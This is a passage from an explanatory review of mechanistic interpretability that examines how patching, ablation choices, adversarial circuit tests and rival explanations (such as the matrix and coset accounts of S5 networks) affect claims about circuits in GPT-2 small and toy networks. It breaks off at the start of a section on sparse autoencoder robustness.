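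The remaining disagreement is partly about what a successful patch should show. There is some evidence that changing the MLP direction can control the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants to edit the model. But the evidence is against the claim that the network normally uses this direction to pass on the order of the names. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*: under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use arbitrarily complicated maps between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. DAS avoids this extreme case by allowing only linear maps, but the toy network shows that a linear map can mislead too.

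### Checks that tell the two cases apart

Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream where possible. Everything that earlier layers add at a token position passes through it, so no earlier component can get around the patch. Their experiments and the later debate suggest several further checks:

- Patch the whole component. If one direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, the network probably doesn't use that direction in the way the patch suggests. A moderate gap is less informative, since even the good direction in the residual stream beat the whole activation, by 140.7% to 123.6%.
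- Remove the disconnected part of the direction, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again. This is straightforward for an MLP. The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so Makelov and colleagues used the directions that the name movers' queries ignore as a substitute.
- Measure how much ordinary inputs differ along the connected part. If they hardly differ, that part is dormant.
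- Find out which components write to the direction and which read it. Only the S-inhibition heads wrote differently to the good direction depending on the order of the names. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.
- Run the same search with random weights in the component, and test the result on examples that the search didn't use.

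The whole-component patch and the random-weight control are probably the most useful of these, because they don't require a known circuit. The check on writers and readers was possible here only because Wang and colleagues had already identified the relevant heads.

### Activations outside their normal range

Interventions can move activations away from their natural distribution, and dormant directions are one example of this more general problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention did this: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and patching with DAS. Christopher Potts co-authored both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

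Combining two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin, so it lies outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which this leads to a wrong conclusion. One of its units computes

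ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is 0 for every natural input, whether from class A or class B. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) raises this unit to 0.5. The network then answers "A", as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that class A never activates.

A patch that takes activations outside their natural range can't affect a claim about the output if the change lies in directions that have no effect on later layers. But a patch that looks harmless in one context may not be harmless in another. Grant and colleagues give an example where the same patch produces a third answer, "C", when the context changes. They recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and checking whether normally silent units become active. They also added a term to the DAS training objective that keeps patched activations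 close to natural ones with the same properties. In a language model, a small weight on this term brought the distributions of patched and natural activations closer together without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, training with a modified version of the term instead of the usual DAS objective reduced a measure of the distance between the distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with both. They caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

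For the same reason, a simple range check can miss the problem. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models report their confidence, the altered activations had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The interventions also worked at one token position but not at others where they moved the activations about as far, which is good evidence against general disruption but doesn't rule out a dormant pathway at that one position. As *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, the change that a learned patch makes is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations. In the toy network, the 2 in the second coordinate of the patched activation (3, 2, 1) reveals the problem, but the activation's length is about 3.7, well between the 1.4 for x = 1 and the 7.1 for x′ = 5.

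Steering research has run into the same difficulty. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that pushing activations in a straight line tends to produce predictions far from the intended ones, and that following the curve along which natural activations lie works better. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations so that steering can stay close to natural ones. Ablation can also put the remaining parts of a circuit in unusual conditions, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one.

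## Three published circuits tested on their worst inputs

A circuit can match the full network on average and still disagree with it badly on some prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measures both the average and the largest disagreements between three circuits from the literature and the full model.

The first was the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The second, the greater-than circuit, is also in GPT-2 small and completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a model with four attention layers and no MLPs. The model is given a Python function and the beginning of the text that documents it, and has to name the next parameter (function input).

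### A million pairs of inputs

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones, then combined every clean input with every corrupted one. They ran the full model on the clean input x to get its probabilities for the next token, M(x). They then ran the circuit on x with resample ablation everywhere outside it. These circuits are sets of connections between components, so wherever a connection was not in the circuit, they replaced what it carried with what it carries on the corrupted input x̃. This gave a second set of probabilities, C(x, x̃). The score for each of the million pairs is the KL divergence

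D = Σ Mₜ ln(Mₜ ÷ Cₜ)

where Mₜ and Cₜ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. If the model is almost certain of one token, D is roughly −ln of the probability that the circuit gives to that token. A divergence of 0.7 then means that the circuit gives it about 50%, and a divergence of 5 means less than 1%.

The original papers paired inputs more carefully. For IOI, the clean and corrupted sentences had the same place and object and differed only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also repeated their test with this kind of pairing.

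| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With free pairing, the IOI circuit does badly even on average. With the original pairing, it does fairly well on most pairs, but the worst pair is about 15 standard deviations above the mean.

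### What went wrong on the worst pairs

On the IOI task, the circuit diverged most from the full model on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", with activations outside the circuit replaced by those from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden. The model answered "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three outputs were "them", "the" and "Daniel".

Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. But the other four pairs involved a basketball. In all ten, a man was giving something to a woman and the corrupted sentence contained only men's names, so gender may matter as much as romance.

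The pattern with objects extends beyond these ten pairs. When the team grouped the whole sample by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the highest percentiles, though it also did badly on some other objects and places. Kisses, necklaces and rings also account for eight of the ten worst cases listed for the original pairing. In one of these, Jacob gave Stephen a necklace, and the circuit gave "Jacob" as the answer with high confidence.

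For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted input, a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit answered "file" in all seven, although the clean functions had no such parameter. The word must have come through connections outside the circuit, so those connections can affect the answer. But each corrupted input appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so the seven pairs are closer to one repeated failure than to seven separate ones.

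The greater-than circuit held up much better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst pairs, and it was predictable which pairs would be worst. Only five completions are valid after "1694 to 16", but 98 are valid after "1601 to 16". If the model spread its probability evenly over the valid numbers, and the circuit's output resembled the output for the corrupted sentence, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. For a clean sentence with 1650, it would be 0.7.

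With the original pairing, the worst greater-than case had a start year of 1520. The model's top completions were 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All are valid, but the model's tendency towards rounder numbers presumably comes from outside the circuit. The task also gives a circuit few opportunities to fail. According to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), all the prompts in the standard dataset come from a single template, and GPT-2 small gets every one right.

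### How many samples a percentile needs

The largest value in a sample depends on luck and tends to rise as the sample grows. Percentiles are more stable, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how large a sample is enough to put an upper bound on a percentile.

Suppose the true p-th percentile of the divergence is x_p, with p written as a fraction. The tester draws n independent pairs, sorts their divergences from low to high, and takes the k-th value as the bound, where k is (p + ε)n rounded up. The margin ε makes the bound slightly too high on purpose. The probability that the bound is at least x_p is then

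P(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y ~ Binomial(n, p)

This holds because the bound is too low only if at least k of the n values fall below x_p, and each value does so with probability p.

For the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the tester needs 1,282 samples. Here k is 0.96 × 1,282, rounded up to 1,231, which leaves 51 larger values. On average, 5% of the sample, or about 64 values, should lie above the true percentile. The bound is too low only if 51 or fewer do, which happens about 5% of the time. A simpler formula, known as Hoeffding's inequality, gives

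n = ln(1/0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 14,979

so the exact calculation saves more than 90% of the work. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples.

A result of this kind lets a researcher say, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of such prompts score worse than some value. It doesn't limit how bad those 5% can be, and it applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. It also assumes that the tester fixes the sample size beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers statistics that remain valid when testers adapt their experiments as results come in, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives guarantees for the process of finding a circuit.

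### How adversarial the test was

Some of the free-pairing divergences don't match the outputs listed beside them, so they need some caution. One greater-than pair has a reported divergence of 5.13, but the model's logits for its top two answers, "89" and "90", were 28.32 and 27.60, and the circuit's were 28.30 and 27.61. Outputs this similar should give a divergence far below 5. Some IOI and docstring pairs have the same problem. In one, the reported divergence is 13.35 although "Erica" was the top answer for both the model and the circuit. The team ran the worst pairs again to obtain these outputs, so something may have differed between the two runs. The examples with the original pairing look consistent with their divergences, so those numbers are safer to rely on.

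With free pairing, each clean input appears in 1,000 pairs, so the million pairs are not independent and the sample-size result doesn't apply directly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which would give about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. The result does apply to the original pairing, for which they drew a million pairs independently.

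The study is also less adversarial than its title suggests, because it samples inputs at random and keeps the worst. Someone searching for failures could start with the necklace sentence, try other names, places and objects, keep the change that increases the divergence most, and repeat. The true worst case is probably worse than the one in the sample. Nobody appears to have published such a search against these three circuits.

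Free pairing may also be an unfair test of the circuits. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the proposed algorithm for IOI never uses the place or the object, so replacing information about them should be harmless. But Wang and colleagues set out to explain how the model chooses between two names, and they scored their circuit on the difference between the names' logits. KL divergence also penalises a circuit for making other words, such as "them", too likely. Wang and colleagues also mostly used average activations for ablation, and the choice of ablation affects such scores. Answering "Jacob" when Jacob was the giver is still a failure, because the circuit is supposed to explain the choice between the names.

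A more general objection comes from Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, who argue that extreme scores on single prompts often come from the way researchers define the score. They study

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's effect ÷ model's effect)|

where the effect is how much the output changes between the corrupted and the clean input. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. This is a good reason to distrust worst cases on that score. KL divergence has no such denominator, so the objection doesn't explain away the failures here.

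How much robustness to require is still debatable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that complete adversarial robustness is too strict a requirement for ablations, because an unrestricted adversary can remove all the noise that pushes the output in one direction and keep all that pushes it in the other.

### The same circuits on other prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on deliberately changed prompts. Like the passages Wang and colleagues had used to confuse the model, these prompts include an extra sentence about Mary before John's gift. Both names then occur twice, so the circuit's algorithm should have no name left to output. They also tried passages that mention Mary three times.

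| Mentions of the recipient | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model performed worse on these passages, but the circuit's performance hardly dropped. The published circuit contains the route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but not the equivalent route from the second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the confusing signal from the second "Mary". The heads then always suppress "John", which happens to be correct.

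Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the harder passages, and the circuits they found used all the same heads and most of the same connections. They conclude that the published circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems fair for the heads, but someone who used this circuit to predict the model's behaviour on the harder passages would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

Even ordinary IOI sentences may involve more than one mechanism. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on which of the two people came first in the sentence. One name-mover head was important in both groups but received quite different signals in each. When the recipient came second, for instance,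 earlier heads marked that name as the second item in a pair. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups depended on the prompt's wording instead.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that the circuits for greater-than and subject-verb agreement also depend on the template. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for a task.

This may be too pessimistic, because circuits that look different can do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's inputs, and the researchers found no reliable evidence of different computations. They changed only the vocabulary, so their result doesn't show whether the same holds when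 the sentence structure changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that carried over to other templates and most alterations, but not to sentences with an extra adverb before the verb.

A circuit can also be stable across prompts without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. With one common method, a median of 89% of the components in a prompt's circuit recurred in at least half the prompts for that task. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. Many of the recurring components may therefore be ones the model needs for almost any task.

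### Prompts that the model gets wrong

A tester can find difficult inputs without a search by choosing ones that the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. Under mean ablation, the published circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Random guessing between the two names would have matched the model on about half of its errors. The circuit chose the correct name more often than the model did, so it explains the model's mistakes poorly.

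Part of the gap could arise because the model's errors tend to have narrow margins, so even a small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. The gap shrank in several tasks but remained in every IOI setting they tested.

They then added parts to the circuit to see what was missing. An extended version reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a separate test set, up from 14.2%, and lost only 0.4 percentage points of agreement on correct answers. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41%. This is good evidence that the original circuit omits something specific. But the repair required 63 additions, each a head at a particular position, to a circuit of 26 heads, which makes the result much harder to summarise in three steps.

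The object was one of the missing influences. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what they would have taken from the word "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 errors that only the extended circuit had reproduced. When they held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects how the model suppresses the giver's name, although it has no role in the published algorithm.

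*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an even larger effect of the object. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with other objects. Any continuation except the right name counted as a failure, so the model may have failed some of these prompts by continuing "gave the keys to" with "the". An SAE latent labelled as cryptographic keys was strongly active on the "keys" prompts and looked like the cause of the failures, but ablating it lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%.

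These results make it more plausible that mentions of kisses and necklaces also affect the model's output through parts of the model outside the published circuit. Nobody has yet traced those failures to particular attention heads.

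## Rival circuits and the scores that choose between them

A circuit that matched the network on every prompt could still be the wrong explanation, because a different explanation might match it just as well. Researchers found this problem in a network small enough to check on every possible input.

### Three accounts of one small network

The network's task is to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five items. There are 120 permutations, and carrying out one after another always gives one of the same 120. They form a mathematical group, written S₅. The network passes the two permutations, p and q, through a single layer of neurons and gives a logit to each of the 120 possible answers. It has only 14,400 possible inputs.

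Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Every permutation p has a matrix ρ(p), and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(p) and ρ(q), uses its neurons to compute ρ(p)ρ(q) = ρ(pq), and scores each candidate answer c by

score of c = tr(ρ(pq)ρ(c⁻¹))

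Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr (the trace) is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For ordinary permutation matrices, the trace is the number of items that stay in place. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes pq and the score is 5. Otherwise the score is at most 3, because no reordering leaves exactly four of five items in place. The networks mostly use smaller matrices, which lowers every score by 1.

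The evidence looked good. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, scores of this form from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The weights that encode the inputs could have used up to 120 dimensions but used only 17, the number those two sets of matrices need.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They thank Nanda, an author of the account they were disputing, for telling them not to hold back. On their account, each neuron tests a simple fact about the answer, such as whether item 1 ends up in place 5. Suppose one permutation moves item 1 to place m, and the other then moves whatever is in place n to place 5. Item 1 ends up in place 5 only if m = n. A neuron can test this by giving the five places the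 values v = 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and computing

ReLU(v(n) − v(m))

This is zero if m = n, but also whenever the difference is negative, so a second neuron computes ReLU(v(m) − v(n)). At least one of the two neurons is active unless item 1 ends up in place 5, so activity in either rules out every answer that puts item 1 there. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of item and place, leave only the right answer.

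The permutations that move item 1 to place 5 form a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅. Most neurons had almost constant activations within each coset of some subgroup, which the matrix account doesn't predict. The researchers also found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

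Both accounts predict the correlation that Chughtai and colleagues found, so the logits could not have shown which account was right. On the coset account, a candidate permutation's score depends on how many facts of the form "item i ends up in place j" it shares with the right answer. The trace counts the same shared placements.

Stander and colleagues therefore tested their account with interventions and got the results they expected. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) found the same pattern when they repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so these networks can't be using cosets.

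| Intervention | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100%, lower loss | 99.88%, lower loss |

The last intervention had seemed to be especially strong evidence, because the matrix account gave no reason to expect an improvement. Wu and colleagues found a more general explanation. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and in their account of the permutation networks the x/2 terms cancel across neurons. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

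Wu and colleagues also found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. For the matrices that networks trained on S₅ use most, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space that the permutations only rearrange among themselves. Each neuron uses two of these vectors, u and u′, and a direction w that all the neurons share:

ReLU(u·ρ(p)w − w·ρ(q)u′)

With neurons for all 25 pairs of vectors, the contributions add up so that a candidate's logit depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. This also explained a puzzle from the first paper, which was why networks learn one of S₅'s two sets of four-by-four matrices much more often than the other. The common set needs 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

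Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine. To measure how much each account explained, Wu and colleagues turned the accounts into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the real network could differ from it, and checks whether the right answer leads by more than that. Across 100 trained networks, all essentially perfect at the task, the guaranteed accuracy from the coset account was 0%. The new account raised it to 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 of the networks departed from their account, so they claim to understand only about half.

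A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against the coset account, since someone might find a better way to turn the account into a proof. The results on addition modulo 53 are more damaging, because they show that the interventions couldn't distinguish a network that uses cosets from one that works differently.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

These three accounts describe the same neurons. In other cases, researchers can disagree about which components belong in the explanation at all. Consider a toy network that should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. It has four hidden units:

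h₁ = a OR b

h₂ = a AND b

h₃ = a AND NOT b

h₄ = b AND NOT a

The network answers 1 whenever h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is above 0.5. With all four units, the sum is 2 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. With h₃ and h₄ set to zero, the sum is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so h₁ and h₂ alone give the right answer on every input. So do h₃ and h₄ alone. The two circuits share no units and use different logic, but both are perfectly faithful.

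Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point to their earlier work on tiny networks, in which many circuits and interpretations passed the same criteria although they were incompatible. They found such circuits even in networks with random behaviour. In the newer study, they asked how much a circuit depends on the data and settings that researchers use to find it. They tested EAP-IG, a popular automated method that estimates how much the output would change if someone patched a connection:

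score of a connection ≈ (a′ − a) · average gradient

Here a and a′ are the activations on the clean and corrupted inputs, and the method averages the gradient of the task score over several steps between the two. The method then builds a circuit from the highest-scoring connections.

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and measured

overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

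Resampling the same prompts with replacement, so that some occurred twice and others not at all, gave an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections with that overlap would share about 14. Newly generated prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.79, which is surprising because these datasets should differ more from one another. This is possibly because resampling leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which gives the method less variety to work with.

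Changing the method's settings made a bigger difference. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts. Error rates therefore gave almost no reason to choose one of these six over another, even though their overlap with a typical (median) circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. The results for indirect object identification (IOI) in the same model are less informative about rival explanations, because those circuits largely failed to reproduce the model's behavior. They had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

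Overlap can also be misleadingly high. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks to predict the next step of simple logic proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The top ten attention heads overlapped a lot, but much less when they broke ties in the heads' scores at random. Suppose that in each network seven heads clearly belong in the top ten and 30 others tie for the last three places. A program that breaks ties by position in a list will pick the same three heads both times, making the networks look more alike than they are. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to a random baseline.

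### Comparisons with random circuits

If many circuits can pass, researchers need to know how demanding the tests are. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out three strict ones:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse (between 40% and 60% of the time).
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
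- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the testers have added to the circuit.

Two circuits programmed into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Removing about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

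The equivalence test ignores the size of a circuit's errors. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors could pass if they went in both directions equally often. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant discrepancy, and a test with too little data may miss a real one.

The study also compares each circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, but a random circuit of that size will nearly always lack something essential. The greater-than circuit has 235 connections, and a random circuit that included each connection independently with 90% probability would contain all of them about twice in 100 billion tries. Beating random circuits shows that a circuit isn't arbitrary, but a carefully chosen rival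 would be a much harder test.

Strangely, for the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing every activation in the model with its value on an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Presumably, the model still works coherently when all its activations come from one altered prompt, but may not when they come from two different prompts.

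### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They conclude that the scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what the circuit has to do. In the IOI task, for example, resampling from a sentence with different names preserves the signal from the rest of the model that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. Zero ablation removes that signal, so the circuit has to supply it too.

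This might not matter if the better of two circuits still scored higher whichever ablation researchers used. Geng and colleagues tested that directly, on pairs of circuits with equal numbers of components. On one set of 100 prompts they measured

F = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's output from the model's)

and on another 100 they measured

Q = share of prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer

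For greater-than, Q was instead the share of valid years. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher F.

The first pairs came from editing published circuits, replacing some connections with the same number of others. For greater-than, F misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling but 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher F was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it. F misranked only 3.9% of those pairs under zero ablation, compared with 33.9% under mean ablation.

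They then ran four automated discovery methods on four language-model tasks and compared each method's circuits with one another. The table gives the share of pairs that F misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from trusting F on a misranked pair.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
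| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The resampling column looks worse than it is. With 100 test prompts, a one-point gap can come down to a single prompt, so many of these errors involve circuits that are about equally good, and some are probably noise. But among the edited circuits for the same four tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling had gaps of at least five points, which are too large to explain this way. Changing the formula for F didn't help much. For the four discovery methods together, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, and two scores based on differences in logits and probabilities misranked 16.4% and 17.6%.

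### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to "context distortion", in which ablation replaces the signals a circuit normally receives from the rest of the model, so the circuit runs under unusual conditions.

For example, suppose that one component of a circuit computes

ReLU(x + c − 3)

where x carries information about the task and c comes from outside the circuit. In normal use, c is always 3, so the component passes on any positive x unchanged. Zero ablation sets c to 0, and the component then outputs nothing unless x is above 3. A circuit that relies on it will score badly. A rival built on a cruder component that doesn't need c may score better, even if the model hardly uses that component. In this example resampling would avoid the problem, because c is 3 on every prompt. If c varied from prompt to prompt, resampling could cause it too.

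To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error had persisted on new prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some signals from outside them to their values in the intact model. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, gave the better circuit the higher score, both on the prompts used for the search and on separate ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

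This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. The figure of 96 is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the search tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair, and two circuits can be ranked in only two ways. Checking on separate prompts guards against a repair that fits only the original prompts, but not against signals that happen to favour the better circuit on both sets of prompts. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reversed the ranking. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a new score.

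### Whether the yardstick is any better

A more basic objection is that Q also relies on ablation. Geng and colleagues always measure it under resampling, so "behaviourally worse" means worse under that ablation. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on greater-than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling often disagree about which circuit is better, but it doesn't by itself show that resampling is right. When F also uses resampling, the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the prompts and between the two measures. The measures can disagree because a small change in probabilities can alter the top answer, while a larger change elsewhere may leave it the same.

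Geng and colleagues accept that matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit is the real mechanism, but they have some evidence that Q falls when a circuit is damaged. Q was 99% for the published IOI circuit and fell steadily to 48% as they replaced more of its connections, up to three quarters. Q is less convincing for the docstring task, where the published circuit gave the model's answer on only 34% of prompts.

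Their tests on small models with known mechanisms partly answer the objection. The true circuits matched the models' answers on at least 97% of prompts. In one of these models, F under zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the true circuit and an edited one. In those comparisons, the circuit with the higher F was on average 61 points worse on Q. Because the researchers knew which circuit was real, this result is a reason to prefer Q that doesn't depend on trusting resampling.

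### Whether several explanations can all be right

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem rival circuits are. Méloux and colleagues think rival circuits challenge any claim to have found the true circuit, and suggest describing a distribution of possible circuits instead. Stander and colleagues want researchers to treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Sheng and Fu describe work that treats having multiple explanations as normal. In that work, Geiger and colleagues argue that one network can have several valid higher-level descriptions, and Chen and colleagues argue that quite different faithful circuits can support the same task.

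Chughtai and colleagues studied whether different networks learn the same thing. Their networks seemed to share a general algorithm but used different sets of matrices from one training run to the next. They called this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which the circuits themselves would be the same. The later work on S₅ undermines their account of the algorithm, but the distinction is still useful. For example, the 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from a language model had different connections but seemed to do the same computation, so comparing their connections overstates how much they differ.

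Multiple explanations are harmless if they describe the same process at different levels of detail, or if the network has several routes to an answer. The toy network with four hidden units has two routes, so it would be a mistake to call either one "the circuit". Someone who deleted h₁ and h₂ to remove the network's ability would find that the network still worked perfectly, even though that circuit had passed every test of sufficiency.

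The matrix and coset accounts of S₅ make conflicting claims about what the same neurons compute. Reporting a distribution of circuits is sensible when results vary with the choice of prompts, but it wouldn't have resolved this dispute, since both teams could already run the network on every input. They needed an experiment for which the two accounts predicted different results, but most of the interventions they tried would have given the same results on a network that used neither algorithm.

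## Sparse autoencoder features when one word changes

Many newer explanations use SAE latents in place of neurons and attention heads. A researcher who labels a latent "legal disputes" usually assumes it would stay active if the wording changed slightly. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* by changing a single token in a text. They chose the change to distort the SAE's description of the text as much as possible.

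### Two questions and one token

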